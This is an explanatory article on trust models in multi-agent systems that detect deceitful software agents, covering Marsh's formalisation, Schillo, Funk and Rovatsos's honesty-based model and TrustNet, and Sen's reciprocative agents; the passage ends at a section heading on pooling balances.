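# Detecting deceitful agents with trust models

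## Deceit and trust in societies of software agents

A software agent is a program that pursues a goal for its owner, such as finding a product, bargaining over a price or arranging a meeting, without waiting for instructions at every step. Many agents dealing with one another form an agent society, which is open if anyone's agent may join or leave. Agents in an open society have different owners, and some owners gain when their agent lies. One defence is a trust model, a procedure that uses a peer's past conduct and other agents' reports to estimate how far an agent can rely on that peer. Researchers began to build trust models in the 1990s, and towards the end of that decade some researchers used them specifically to detect deceitful members of a society.

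Deceit here means conduct meant to make another agent believe something false. Babak Sadighi Firozabadi and Andrew Jones used a similar definition at a workshop in 1998. According to *The challenge of trust* (Falcone and Firozabadi, 1999), they defined a liar as an agent that makes another agent believe something the liar does not itself believe. An agent that passes on an honest mistake is therefore not a liar. Firozabadi and Jones also argued that a deception succeeds only if the victim trusts the deceiver, because the false message has no effect unless the victim takes it as sufficient evidence. This makes trust an awkward defence against deceit, since deceivers need it to succeed.

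### The benevolence assumption

Early designers of software agents had little need to consider deceit or trust. They worked in distributed artificial intelligence, which studies how several programs solve problems together, and they used several programs mainly because a group might finish a task faster than one program or manage a task that one could not. Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) observed in *Deals Among Rational Agents* that virtually everyone in the area gave the agents identical, or at least compatible, goals. Such agents share data and hypotheses freely and carry out whatever tasks their peers request. Rosenschein and Genesereth called this the benevolent agent assumption. It is reasonable when a single team writes all the programs, because nobody can then profit from a lie.

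It fails once the agents have different owners. One of their examples was an automated secretary that has to agree on a meeting time with somebody else's secretary while representing what its own employer wants. Their model allowed for conflicting goals, but agents whose offers matched had to carry out the deal, and the model did not allow for lies about intentions. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, quotes Rosenschein as saying in 1985 that the agents must be known to be trustworthy and that the model would need more work to handle any that were not. Marsh thought the assumption of trustworthiness was misguided. It holds up in a laboratory, where experimenters study cooperation and expect to find it, but he saw no reason to expect it to hold anywhere else.

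Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994), in *Designing Conventions for Automated Negotiation*, pointed out that a personal agent would have to deal with the agents of other people and of companies. The difficulty of dealing with strangers was clear in electronic markets. According to the call for papers for *Deception, Fraud and Trust in Agent Societies*, a workshop at the 1998 Autonomous Agents conference (AA'98), traders on a network deal with many partners they don't know and usually never meet, and they exchange messages that anyone can copy without leaving a trace. Cryptography solves only part of this problem. A digital signature shows who sent a promise and that nobody altered it on the way, but not whether the sender will keep it.

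### One bad outcome, four causes

Suppose a buyer's agent in an electronic market pays a seller's agent for a hundred sensors that it needs by Friday. On Friday nothing has arrived. At least four different histories could lie behind this:

- A lie about intentions: the seller announced that it would ship by Friday and never meant to.
- A lie about a third party: the buyer did not know the seller and picked it because a former customer reported that it always ships promptly. The customer knew that it usually ships late. The seller itself had made no claim about dates.
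- Open selfishness: the seller's published terms let it resell the goods to a higher bidder at any time before dispatch, and a higher bidder turned up.
- Incompetence or bad luck: the seller meant to ship but had miscounted its stock, or the carrier lost the parcel.

In every case, the buyer records that it paid and did not receive the goods. If it lowers its estimate of a seller by a fixed amount after each failed delivery, it treats the fraud and the lost parcel alike. After the false recommendation, it penalises the seller but not the agent that lied.

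A longer record sometimes helps distinguish deceit from bad luck, because bad luck averages out and a seller that cheats on most orders soon looks different from one that has an occasional accident. But counting deliveries, however many, can't distinguish an honest seller whose carrier loses one parcel in twenty from a deceitful one that keeps the money on one order in twenty, picked at random. The observer needs some other signal. One candidate is the gap between what an agent announces and what it does, which Schillo, Funk and Rovatsos used as the basis for their trust model. Checking for this gap clears an openly selfish seller of deceit, because it promised nothing, but doesn't clear the honest seller with the bad carrier, whose promise also went unfulfilled.

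The cause of a seller's failure matters when the buyer decides what else to do with that seller, though perhaps not for its next order of sensors. A seller that miscounts may manage a smaller order, and an openly selfish one may still be a truthful source about other traders. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone drew part of this distinction at the 1998 workshop. In their analysis, an agent that relies on a peer for a task holds separate beliefs about the peer's competence (it can do the task) and its willingness (it intends to). The miscounting seller fails to meet the buyer's belief about competence, and the fraudulent seller fails to meet the one about willingness.

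Agents can also deceive without saying anything false. Castelfranchi, Falcone and Fiorella de Rosis classified the forms of deceit possible in GOLEM, a test system for social cooperation among agents. An agent can lie in an explicit message, bluff through its behaviour, or deceive passively by letting another agent stay ignorant of something crucial. GOLEM's agents can also mislead by accident, since they do not know all the effects of their own actions, but such accidents are not deceit as defined above.

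### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard laboratory version of such dealings is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Defection is the selfish move, such as keeping the payment and not sending the goods. The usual payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
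|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two play only once, defection is the better reply to either move. It earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The column player can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, though both would have got 3 by cooperating.

Repetition changes the calculation, because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. Let *w* be the probability that, after any round, the same two players meet again. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and defects ever after. Cooperating throughout then yields an expected total of 3/(1 − *w*). Defecting from the start yields 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). The two totals are equal at *w* = 1/2, and above that value cooperation yields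 more. Political scientists call this influence of later rounds on current choices the shadow of the future. It is weak in an open society, where an agent can leave after a profitable defection and perhaps return under a new name.

Marsh complained that the basic game is confrontational and gives the players no real chance to communicate. This is a serious gap for the study of deceit, because defection is deceitful only when a player has led its partner to expect cooperation. Otherwise it is openly selfish. If players can make announcements before they move, a player that intends to defect can gain by lying. It gets 1 from a wary partner and 5 from one that believes its promise to cooperate.

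### Observation, testimony and reputation

Repeated play also gives agents evidence about one another. An agent makes a direct observation when it deals with a peer itself or watches the peer deal with others. It has most reason to believe this kind of evidence, but an agent that learns about a cheat by trading with it has already lost money. Direct observations are also scarce, since a buyer in a market with thousands of traders may never meet the same seller twice.

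Agents ask each other how other agents have behaved. A witness is an agent that reports its own observations of a third agent, and the report is its testimony. Reputation is an estimate of an agent's conduct built from the testimony of several witnesses. A trust value is one agent's numerical estimate of how reliable another will be. It may draw on direct observation, reputation or both, and it may conflict with the reputation. For example, a buyer cheated twice by a popular seller has good reason to give that seller a low trust value, whatever other customers report.

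An agent that asks others about a possible partner can be deceived by their answers, as the false recommendation in the sensor example showed. In his contribution to the 1998 workshop, Robert Demolombe called an agent sincere if it believes what it tells another, credible if what it believes is true, and cooperative if it tells the other what it believes. A witness that lies is not sincere. A confused witness is sincere but not credible, and one that keeps its bad experiences to itself is not cooperative, so its testimony is incomplete. An agent that receives a misleading report cannot tell from the report which of these problems caused it, but it can discount the witness by giving its testimony less weight in future. This limits the damage, although the agent still does not know whether the witness lied.

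### Marsh's formalisation

*Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015) credits Marsh's thesis with first making trust measurable in computer science. Marsh gave trust a value from −1 up to, but not including, +1. He excluded +1 because it would mean blind trust, and an agent that trusts blindly no longer considers the matter. A value of 0 differs from distrust, since the agent may never have met the peer or its experiences may cancel out. A value of −1 is complete distrust, which an agent should reach only by judging what the peer has done.

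He separated three quantities: basic trust, an agent's general disposition to trust; general trust, its trust in one particular peer; and situational trust, its trust in that peer for the task at hand. A person might trust a brother to drive to the airport, in Marsh's example, and not to fly the plane. For a given task the agent computes

situational trust = utility × importance × general trust

where utility is what the agent stands to gain and importance is how much the task matters to it just now. It estimates general trust from remembered dealings with the peer in similar situations. Marsh's "realist" takes the mean of the remembered values, the optimist the highest and the pessimist the lowest. An optimist with one good memory of a seller and a string of bad ones will therefore go on using the good one, for as long as its memory reaches back that far.

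The agent then compares the result with a threshold:

cooperation threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + general trust) × importance

An agent cooperates if its situational trust exceeds the threshold. With a utility of 0.8, an importance of 0.5 and a general trust of 0.6, situational trust is 0.24. If the risk is 0.4 and the competence is 0.7, the threshold is about 0.15, so the agent cooperates. If bad dealings then reduce general trust to 0.3, this both lowers situational trust to 0.12 and raises the threshold to 0.20, so the agent refuses.

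The threshold formula goes wrong when trust is negative, as it would be for suspected cheats. Suppose general trust is −0.8, competence 0.3, risk 0.5, utility 0.5 and importance 1. Situational trust is then −0.4. The threshold's divisor is negative, which makes the threshold −1. Since −0.4 is greater than −1, the agent cooperates with a peer that it both distrusts and thinks incompetent. Marsh called such thresholds nonsensical and considered taking general trust back out of the formula, which in this example would raise the threshold to about 1.7 and rule out cooperation.

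A more serious limitation here is that the calculation does not represent lying. It has a separate term for competence, so it can treat an incompetent peer somewhat differently from an unwilling one, but the agent does not compare what a peer announced with what it did. Marsh left deceit to his chapter on future directions. He did encounter a related problem when he considered letting an agent take into account how much its peer trusts it. The agent can find this out only by asking, and the peer may not answer truthfully. Marsh remarked that agents transparent enough to remove that doubt would have little need for trust.

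### The workshops and the missing theory of deception

Castelfranchi, Falcone, Firozabadi and Yao-Hua Tan organised a workshop in Minneapolis on 9 May 1998. Its call for papers asked for a principled theory of trust and "a general and principled theory of deception". Falcone and Firozabadi report many and varied contributions on trust but few papers on deception. Most participants treated deception as "a sort of game topic" whose relevance to agents nobody had yet made clear.

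The meeting became a series of workshops. *Trust in Cyber-societies* (Falcone, Singh and Tan, 2001) collects work from the one held in Barcelona in June 2000. *Explaining reputation assessments* (2020) cites papers from the fourth workshop, in 2001, which was still called "Deception, Fraud and Trust in Agent Societies", and from the sixteenth, in 2013, by then called "Trust in Agent Societies".

Castelfranchi and Tan (2001), in *The role of trust and deception in virtual societies*, argued that trust and deception should be studied together. They held that artificial agents dealing with people have to reason about both how trustworthy a person is and what deceptive actions that person may take, and that the existing literature covered trust much better than deception. Their argument gains some support from Firozabadi and Jones's point that a lie works only on a victim who trusts. A theory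 of trust describes when an agent should accept a message, and a deceiver can study any such rule and satisfy it. To anticipate that, a designer needs an account of what deceivers want and how they try to get it. More than twenty years later, Sarkadi (2024), in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, still found no computational theory that could explain the role of deception in societies of humans and machines.

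## Schillo, Funk and Rovatsos: comparing what agents announce with what they do

Michael Schillo, Petra Funk and Michael Rovatsos based their trust model on the gap between what agents announce and what they do. They presented it in *Who can you trust*, a paper for the 1999 workshop on deception, fraud and trust, and in *Using trust for detecting deceitful agents in artificial societies*, a 2000 article in the journal *Applied Artificial Intelligence*. Schillo (2000) explained the reasoning at greater length in his degree thesis, *Vertrauen und Betrug in Multi-Agenten Systemen* ("Trust and Fraud in Multi-Agent Systems"), which the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence issued as a report.

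Schillo began by asking how an agent can find out whether another agent means to cheat it. He took two answers from work by Armstrong and Durfee. A society could use police agents to remove its deceitful members, but a police agent often acts only after somebody has been harmed. Alternatively, each agent could judge for itself how dangerous a peer is and refuse to deal with it. Armstrong and Durfee preferred the second approach, as did Schillo's group. According to *Who can you trust*, agents then punish deceit through their own social behaviour, and the society needs neither a trusted third party nor an authority with special powers.

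Schillo assumed that an agent judging others for itself would have little evidence. Some earlier researchers had agents work out a peer's exact strategy by treating it as a finite automaton, a machine whose next move depends on which of a fixed number of internal states it is in. Others used statistical methods that need many observations, or told the agents one another's strategies. Schillo thought these approaches were unrealistic in an open system, where strangers don't disclose their strategies and an agent can't accept a long run of bad deals just to learn whom to avoid. His agents instead estimate how often a peer keeps its word, and they ask witnesses when their own observations are too few or too old.

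### The game with announcements

To test the model, the group needed a setting in which agents could lie. Schillo's objection to Marsh's experiments was that the agents had no way to tell each other what they intended, so fraud could not occur. In those experiments one agent could also force a game on another, which left part of the result to chance. His own game, which he called the openly played prisoner's dilemma with partner selection, removes both limits. A round runs as follows:

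1. The agents look for partners. Schillo used the contract net protocol, a procedure in which one agent (the manager) invites offers, other agents reply with bids, and the manager picks among them. Both sides can consider whom they want to play.
2. The partners announce how they will play, either "cooperate" or "defect". Nothing binds them to the announcement.
3. They play an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.
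4. Each agent learns the result of its own game and of some of the games between other agents, though not all of them.

An agent can also ask witnesses what they have seen of a possible partner.

Announcements matter a good deal for the choice of partner, even though defection always earns more in a single game. Let *q* be the probability that a given partner cooperates. With the usual payoffs, an agent that cooperates expects 3*q* points from the game and an agent that defects expects 1 + 4*q*. Both amounts grow with *q*. A cooperator expects 2.7 points from a partner with *q* = 0.9 and 0.6 from one with *q* = 0.2, while a defector expects 4.6 and 1.8. Cooperators and defectors therefore want the same partners, so an agent that plans to defect has a reason to announce that it will cooperate.

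Schillo's definition of the dilemma also requires that two rounds of mutual cooperation give a player a higher total payoff than exploiting once and being exploited once. The usual payoffs satisfy this condition, since 3 + 3 is more than 5 + 0. The condition matters mainly when players can communicate. Without it, they might agree to take turns exploiting each other, and a defection would then be part of an honest bargain.

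### Honesty and cooperation as separate scores

Because agents announce what they will do, an observer can see in each game both whether an agent cooperated and whether it did what it had announced. Schillo called a disposition to cooperate "altruism" and distinguished it from honesty. Together they give four kinds of conduct, which the table illustrates with the seller of sensors from the earlier example.

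| Announcement | Move | Honest | Cooperative | The seller of sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Yes | Yes | Promises to ship by Friday and does |
| Cooperate | Defect | No | No | Promises to ship by Friday and keeps the money |
| Defect | Defect | Yes | No | Warns that it will sell to a higher bidder and does |
| Defect | Cooperate | No | Yes | Warns that it will sell to a higher bidder and ships anyway |

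Schillo criticised Marsh for equating trust with an expectation of cooperation. On that view, an openly selfish seller looks the same as a fraudulent one because both defect, whereas a separate honesty score distinguishes them.

In the last row of the table, a seller threatens to let the buyer down and then delivers. The honesty score counts this false announcement against the seller, although nobody has lost anything. The seller may have been bluffing to keep other buyers away, or it may have changed its mind. Broken promises raise the same doubt, since an agent that sincerely announces cooperation and later changes its mind did not deceive anyone when it spoke. The score measures whether an agent's actions match its announcements, which is evidence about deceit but not a direct measure of it.

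Honesty and willingness to cooperate both come in degrees, so real agents do not fit neatly into four types. An agent might cooperate in 30 games out of 100 and do what it announced in 80. The honesty score alone can mislead, because the share of an agent's offers that are true also depends on how often it intends to cooperate. Suppose an agent intends to cooperate in 10 games out of 100 and to defect in the other 90, and announces its real intention nine times out of ten. It makes 9 true offers of cooperation and 9 false ones, because it misstates a tenth of its 90 planned defections. Half of its offers are lies, although its honesty is 0.9. An agent with the same honesty that intends to cooperate half the time makes 45 true offers and 5 false ones, so 90% of its offers are true.

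The general calculation, which follows from Bayes' rule, is

reliability of an offer to cooperate = *a* × *h* ÷ (*a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *h*))

where *a* is the share of games in which the agent intends to cooperate and *h* is the chance that it announces its intention truthfully. Schillo likewise defined the trustworthiness of an offer to cooperate as a quantity of its own, distinct from altruism and from honesty. He took the framework for the final decision from Castelfranchi and Falcone, whose model of trust needs an estimate of the partner's intentions but takes that estimate as given. Schillo supplied a way to compute it.

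When *a* is 0.5, the formula implies, counterintuitively, that an agent that almost always lies is more informative than one that lies half the time. If an agent's honesty is 0.01, "I will defect" means that it will cooperate in 99 cases out of 100, so its announcements are very useful when reversed. Announcements from an agent with honesty 0.5 carry no information. A liar therefore does best to tell the truth fairly often, and a detector that looks only for consistent liars will find the least dangerous ones.

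### The honesty ratio

The group's trust value is the share of observed cases in which the peer was honest:

trust value = *e* ÷ *n*

Here *n* is the number of games for which the agent knows both the peer's announcement and move, and *e* is the number of those games in which the two agreed. An agent that has seen a peer keep 8 of 10 announcements gives it a trust value of 0.8 and treats this as the probability that the peer will keep the next one. Schillo preferred a probability to a yes-or-no verdict because it allows for degrees of trust, and because an agent doesn't have to discard everything it hears from sources below some threshold.

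The ratio doesn't reflect how many announcements it is based on. A peer that has kept 3 out of 3 announcements has the same trust value of 1 as a peer that has kept 30 out of 30. But an agent that keeps only 66% of its announcements has about a 29% chance (0.66³) of a clean record over 3 games, and a chance of around four in a million over 30. A clean record over 30 games therefore practically rules out such an agent, while one over 3 games is little evidence against it.

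A simple fix is to add one imaginary honest act and one imaginary dishonest act to every record, a method known as Laplace's rule of succession. The formula becomes (*e* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), which gives 0.8 for 3 out of 3 and 0.97 for 30 out of 30. It also gives 0.5 to a peer with no record, for which the plain ratio is undefined. Whether 0.5 is sensible for strangers depends on the society. It is much too high if most newcomers are deceivers who have returned under a new name.

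Short records can also do lasting harm to honest agents. An agent with honesty 0.99 has a 1% chance of breaking its word in the first game that another agent observes. If it does, the observer gives it a trust value of 0. If the observer then refuses to play with it, the agent can recover only if the observer watches its games with others or asks other agents about it. So an agent needs testimony even when it has no particular suspicion of anybody.

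### Witnesses who withhold good news

Schillo distinguished two ways testimony can mislead. A witness may honestly report the games it has seen, but these may be too few or unrepresentative, or it may manipulate what it reports. Ordinary statistics can deal with a poor sample, but Schillo argued that manipulation requires further analysis of how the witness behaves and what it wants.

In the group's model, witnesses can manipulate only by withholding favourable observations. They do not invent observations or hide unfavourable ones. A plausible motive is that an agent that knows a reliable partner may not want competitors to find that partner, whereas it loses nothing by warning them about a cheat. Restricting witnesses to omissions also makes some sense, because other agents may have watched the same game and could expose an invented result, but could not easily prove that a witness had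 left out something it saw.

If an agent knows roughly how often a witness withholds favourable observations, it can estimate how many are missing. Suppose a witness reports that a peer was honest 6 times and dishonest 4 times (these figures are illustrative, not from the group's experiments). The report alone gives a trust value of 6/10, or 0.6. But if the witness hides each honest act with probability 0.25, it passes on about three quarters of them, so the 6 reported honest acts point to about 6 ÷ 0.75 = 8 actual ones. The 4 dishonest acts need no correction, so the estimate becomes 8/12, or about 0.67.

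In general, if the witness reports *k* honest and *d* dishonest acts and hides honest ones with probability *s*, the agent computes

corrected trust value = [*k* ÷ (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*k* ÷ (1 − *s*) + *d*]

The figure of 8 is only an estimate. A witness that saw 7 honest acts is just as likely to report 6 as one that saw 8, and a witness that saw 6 or 11 might also have reported 6. If the agent has no prior reason to favour one number over another, the true number lies between 6 and 11 with a probability of about 95%, which puts the corrected trust value between 0.60 and 0.73. The correction removes the bias on average but adds some noise.

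It also depends on knowing *s*. An agent might estimate *s* by comparing a witness's testimony with its own observations of the same games. If the agent saw 12 honest acts that the witness must also have seen, and the witness mentioned 9, then 0.25 is a reasonable guess. But an agent with few observations of its own has little to compare, and it is the one that most needs testimony. A newcomer has to take *s* from somewhere else or guess, and the guess affects the result. If the witness in the example hides half of the honest acts, the corrected value is 12/16, or 0.75, and if it hides none, the original 0.6 was right.

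The correction fails badly when witnesses invent things. For example, a deceiver might keep its word in only 2 games out of 10, and an accomplice might add 10 fictitious honest acts when it testifies. The agent then hears of 12 honest and 8 dishonest acts, which would give a trust value of 0.6. But it assumes that the accomplice left out some honest acts, so it raises the 12 to 16 and gets 0.67, when the true rate is 0.2. Slander causes the opposite problem. If a witness reports no honest acts, the correction can't add any, since zero divided by 0.75 is still zero. Later trust models tackle invented ratings by giving less weight to witnesses whose reports prove wrong.

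How much this assumption limits the model depends on who the witnesses are. It fits rival buyers fairly well, because they all dislike being cheated and have reason to hide a good supplier. It fits much less well where a seller can set up agents to praise it.

### The TrustNet

A single witness is rarely enough, and an agent may not know the witness. The group's TrustNet, a data structure for such cases, is a graph of witnesses and the agents they report on. An agent uses its TrustNet to trace each piece of testimony back to the source. If A has dealt with B and B has told A about C, A can form an opinion of C by combining B's report with its own opinion of B.

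Schillo insisted that trust is not transitive, so A may trust B, and B may trust C, without A having grounds to trust C. B might be a reliable trading partner but a poor source of information, or C might treat B better than it treats others. Witnesses pass reports of their observations along the graph, and A forms its own judgement from these, using its view of each witness to decide how to interpret them.

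To illustrate how this might work over two steps, suppose B passes on three quarters of its favourable observations and reports 6 honest and 4 dishonest acts by C. As before, A estimates C's honesty at 0.67. C then reports 4 honest and 2 dishonest acts by a fourth agent, D. If A uses 0.67 as the chance that C passes on a favourable observation, it estimates that D performed 4 ÷ 0.67 = 6 honest acts and gives D a trust value of 6/8, or 0.75.

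Oddly, though, the less honest A believes C to be, the more this calculation makes A trust D. If C's honesty were only 0.1, A would conclude that C had seen about 40 honest acts and hidden 36 of them, and it would give D a trust value of 40/42, or 0.95. Discounting C's testimony would have the opposite effect. The result comes from assuming both that dishonest witnesses only ever omit good news and that agents which break their announcements also withhold observations. There is little reason to make the second assumption. Schillo's definitions distinguish honesty about intentions from honesty in passing on observations, and a trader could well keep its contracts while hiding what it knows about its suppliers.

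Several witnesses may also have watched the same games. Schillo named combining their testimonies as one of two key difficulties for any model of trust. The other is how trust changes when an agent knows of a peer's behaviour only by hearsay. Suppose B watched games 1 to 6 of some agent and C watched games 4 to 9, and the agent broke its word only in game 5. Each witness truthfully reports 5 honest acts out of 6. Adding the reports gives A 10 out of 12, or 0.83, but the agent's actual record is 8 out of 9, or 0.89, because A has counted the same broken promise twice. A can avoid this error if the witnesses identify the games they are reporting on. If they give only totals, A cannot tell whether they are reporting one lie or two.

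Overlap also affects the correction for hidden observations. If two witnesses each independently hide a quarter of the honest acts, the chance that both hide a given act they both saw is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. An agent that divides by 0.75 after merging their reports will therefore overestimate how many honest acts are missing from the games both witnesses saw.

The graph can also contain cycles, which Schillo discusses in the thesis. For example, B may testify about C while C testifies about B. How A reads each agent's report then depends on its opinion of the other, so a program that simply follows the links will loop forever unless some rule breaks the cycle. The choice of rule can affect the result when A has observed neither B nor C, because their testimony about each other gives A no independent starting point.

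### What the experiments found

In his thesis, Schillo tested the model on simulated societies of agents that differed in altruism and honesty. The four honesty levels were 0.01, 0.33, 0.66 and 0.99. Agents had no prior information about how the others behaved. He measured the points that agents earned and, separately, how well their models described their peers' behaviour.

For the main comparison, he ran groups of agents at each honesty level with and without the TrustNet. He then varied the make-up of the society, the amount of communication allowed, and the number of games agents could observe in each round. In the societies he examined, agents that exchanged information with trustworthy peers gained more than 15% in performance. They judged their partners more accurately and could assess agents they had never observed themselves.

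The gain was larger when agents could make fewer observations of their own, and it grew with the amount of communication. Even very little communication made a clear difference. Schillo took this as a sign that the approach would also work where sending messages uses a lot of resources.

Sampling theory suggests an explanation for these results. If a peer keeps 66% of its announcements, an agent that has seen 2 of its games will estimate this rate with a typical error (one standard deviation) of about 0.33. If witnesses report 8 more games, the error drops to 0.15. For an agent that has already seen 50 games, 8 more reports only reduce the error from 0.067 to 0.062. The earliest reports are therefore by far the most useful, provided that the witnesses are accurate or the agent can correct for their omissions.

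By the same arithmetic, testimony is mainly useful for exposing agents that lie occasionally. An agent with honesty 0.01 gives itself away in its first or second game, so witnesses are hardly needed. An agent with honesty 0.66 has a 44% chance of a clean record over two games but less than a 2% chance over ten, so a group of observers can catch it where a lone observer may miss it.

Because the control groups could still watch games for themselves, comparing against them isolates the effect of testimony quite well. Schillo also varied altruism and honesty, the composition of the society, and the limits on communication and observation. The effect of announcements is not isolated, because none of these comparisons tested his model against one that records only whether a peer cooperated and ignores what it had said. The experiments are therefore good evidence that agents benefit from sharing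 observations, but much weaker evidence that the honesty score, the distinctive part of the model, is responsible for the benefit.

A gain in points is also an indirect measure of detection, because an agent can score well by finding a few dependable partners while misjudging most of the society. The improvement in the agents' models of their peers measures detection more directly, but an average improvement does not show how many honest agents were suspected or how many deceivers were not.

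Schillo gave the TrustNet to groups at all four honesty levels, including the agents with honesty 0.01, which almost never did what they announced. Deceivers earn the most from partners who cooperate, so a trust model that identifies cooperative agents helps them find victims, just as it helps other agents defend themselves. When every agent has one, whether honest agents come out ahead depends on how quickly news of a deception spreads.

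### From the game to the market

In both papers, the group claims that its scenario maps directly onto electronic commerce. Partner selection corresponds fairly naturally to the search for a supplier or customer, the announcement to an offer or contract, the move to delivery or payment, and testimony to what traders tell one another about past deals. The contract net protocol already resembles a call for tenders. Schillo had in mind selfish companies that have to cooperate to do a job efficiently, in a market too large or too fast-changing for anyone to know all the participants.

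He listed other uses in which an agent has to rely on strangers, including managing public keys in cryptography, protecting mobile agents (programs that move from one computer to another), routing messages over trustworthy computers, and cooperating to search the internet for information.

A survey of German-speaking companies suggests that businesses worried about the problem. Padovan (2000) cites the survey, which collected 738 completed questionnaires, in *Ein Vertrauens- und Reputationsmodell für Multi-Agenten Systeme*, a dissertation at the University of Freiburg. When asked about cooperation with other firms, 62.6% of respondents said that judging a potential partner's capabilities was an important or very important problem, and 60.6% said the same of judging its trustworthiness. The figures fit Castelfranchi and Falcone's distinction between competence and willingness, and they suggest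 that a model of honesty alone would cover about half of what these companies wanted to know.

Padovan also tested a central reputation authority in AVALANCHE, a prototype marketplace for software agents. He feared that deceitful outsiders could gain an advantage over honest traders and eventually bring down the whole system. In some of his experiments the agents consulted the central authority, and in others they relied on their own reputation information. A central authority can compare reports from the entire market, which makes overlapping testimony easier to handle, but everyone has to trust it. Schillo's group wanted to avoid that dependence, so each of their agents had to collect and correct testimony for itself.

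The mapping from the game to trade is weakest for announcements, which the honesty score depends on. In the game, announcements and moves use the same two words, and an observer learns both. Traders usually negotiate in private. An outsider may find out that a buyer never received its sensors without learning whether the seller had promised them by Friday. The outsider then can't tell a fraudulent seller from an openly selfish one, and can again only count defections. The buyer can describe the promise, but the outsider then has only the buyer's testimony about the announcement and hasn't observed it directly.

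A digitally signed promise would help here, because the buyer could show it to anyone. Delivery is harder to prove, so a dishonest buyer could present a genuine promise and falsely claim that the seller broke it.

Commercial promises are also more open to interpretation than moves in a game. Two customers may disagree about whether a seller that promised to "ship promptly" kept its word. Even a precise promise can be partly kept, as when a seller delivers 97 of 100 sensors on time and the remaining 3 on Monday. Calculating the ratio requires classing this delivery as either honest or dishonest. A strict rule treats the seller the same as one that sent nothing, while a lenient rule gives it an incentive to deliver slightly less each time. The ratio also doesn't account for what was at stake. A seller that keeps its word on 19 orders worth 10 dollars each and then cheats on one worth 1,000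 has a trust value of 0.95, though it has honoured only 16% of its promises by value.

The game also leaves out accidents. An agent that decides to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma does cooperate, so it breaks its announcement only by choice, whereas an agent in a market may break one because a parcel was lost or stock was miscounted.

Using the ratio to predict an agent's behaviour also assumes that the agent behaves consistently. Old and recent observations count equally, so 40 kept promises followed by 10 broken ones still produce a trust value of 0.8. Agents can exploit this by behaving well only until others trust them, a weakness that Salehi-Abari and White tried to counter in *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems*. An agent may also treat some partners better than others. A seller that keeps every promise to its large customers and half of its promises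 to small ones may have an honesty ratio of 0.9 if most of its business is with large customers. A small buyer that collects testimony from the whole market will then estimate a 90% chance of getting its goods, when its real chance is 50%, and more testimony of the same kind will increase its confidence in the wrong estimate.

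## Sen and colleagues: sharing opinions when some agents lie

Witnesses in the model of Schillo's group can hide good news but cannot invent anything. *Believing Others* (Sen, Biswas and Debnath, 2000) drops that restriction. Its witnesses can slander helpful agents and praise selfish ones, alone or together, and the experiments test whether agents that return favours should still believe one another's opinions. Sen (2002) published a longer journal version, *Believing others*, with new runs of the experiments using code that Partha Sarathi Dutta had redesigned.

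The agents do not announce what they will do, so an observer cannot check their actions against their statements. Instead, each agent records the favours it has given and received. An agent that never returns favours is deceitful only if it also lies about other agents.

### Deciding whom to help

The rule for granting favours comes from Sen (1996), in *Reciprocity*. He was dissatisfied with tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating with whoever cooperated last time, because it ignores the size of a favour. In his example, A spends five minutes collecting B's photographs from a shop and then asks B for a lift to the airport, and under tit-for-tat B has to agree even though the trip will take B two hours.

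Sen's agents, which he called reciprocative, help with a probability that depends on the cost of the favour and on the balance so far. The helper's balance with another agent is the total cost that agent has saved it, minus what it has spent on helping that agent. The rule is

probability of helping = 1 ÷ (1 + exp[(*c* − *β* × *A* − *B*) ÷ *τ*])

where *c* is the extra cost of this favour, *A* is the average cost of the helper's own tasks and *B* is its balance with the agent asking. The constant *β* sets how much a stranger can ask for. With a balance of zero, a favour that costs *β* × *A* has an even chance. The constant *τ* controls how sharply the probability falls as the cost rises.

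The agents in the experiments deliver packets from a central depot to points one to three units away along one of four roads. An agent delivering its own packet does work equal to twice the distance, because it has to come back. It can instead ask other agents at the depot to take the packet. The helper does one extra unit of work for each unit of distance it carries the packet, plus the longer return journey if it has to go beyond its own destination. A helper already travelling three units can therefore deliver a packet at distance two with 2 extra units of work, which saves the owner 4. Every possible favour saves more work than it takes, so the group does the least work when everybody helps.

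An average packet goes two units out and costs 4 to deliver. With *β* = 0.5 and *τ* = 0.75, a stranger asking for a favour that costs 2 gets it with probability 0.5, and one asking for a favour that costs 3 gets it with probability 0.21. If the helper agrees to the first request and the stranger never repays it, the helper's balance with the stranger is −2, and the chance of a second favour of the same size drops to about 0.07. If the stranger repays it with a favour that saves the helper 4, the balance becomes +2 and the chance rises to 0.93. The stranger's balance can be positive too, since it has also saved 4 at a cost of 2, so two reciprocative agents soon help each other almost every time.

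### What selfish agents gain

Selfish agents in these experiments ask for help and never give it. Each can get a favour or two from every reciprocative agent before that agent stops helping. In 1996 Sen tested groups of 100 agents, 25 of them selfish. The selfish agents did better when there were few packets to deliver, but the reciprocative agents overtook them when there were many, because a selfish agent eventually runs out of agents willing to help it, while reciprocative agents can trade favours indefinitely.

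The balance also does not record refusals, because it changes only when somebody helps. An agent that has refused ten requests still has the same balance as a stranger if it has not yet received a favour. Sen noticed this and suggested lowering the balance after each refusal.

Caution limits reciprocative agents' losses but makes them slower to form partnerships with one another. The 2002 experiments used 100 agents with 500 packets each, and an agent working alone needed about 2,000 units of time. With *β* at 0.5, Sen found that reciprocative agents finished sooner than selfish ones until selfish agents made up about 80% of the group. At about 90%, reciprocative agents did more work than they would have alone. With *β* at 2, selfish agents finished sooner in every mix. Under the formula, a stranger can then take three favours costing 2 each before its chance of getting a fourth drops to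 one half. Yet when only 10% of agents were selfish, both types did better with the higher *β*, because reciprocative agents formed partnerships with one another more readily.

### Pooling balances

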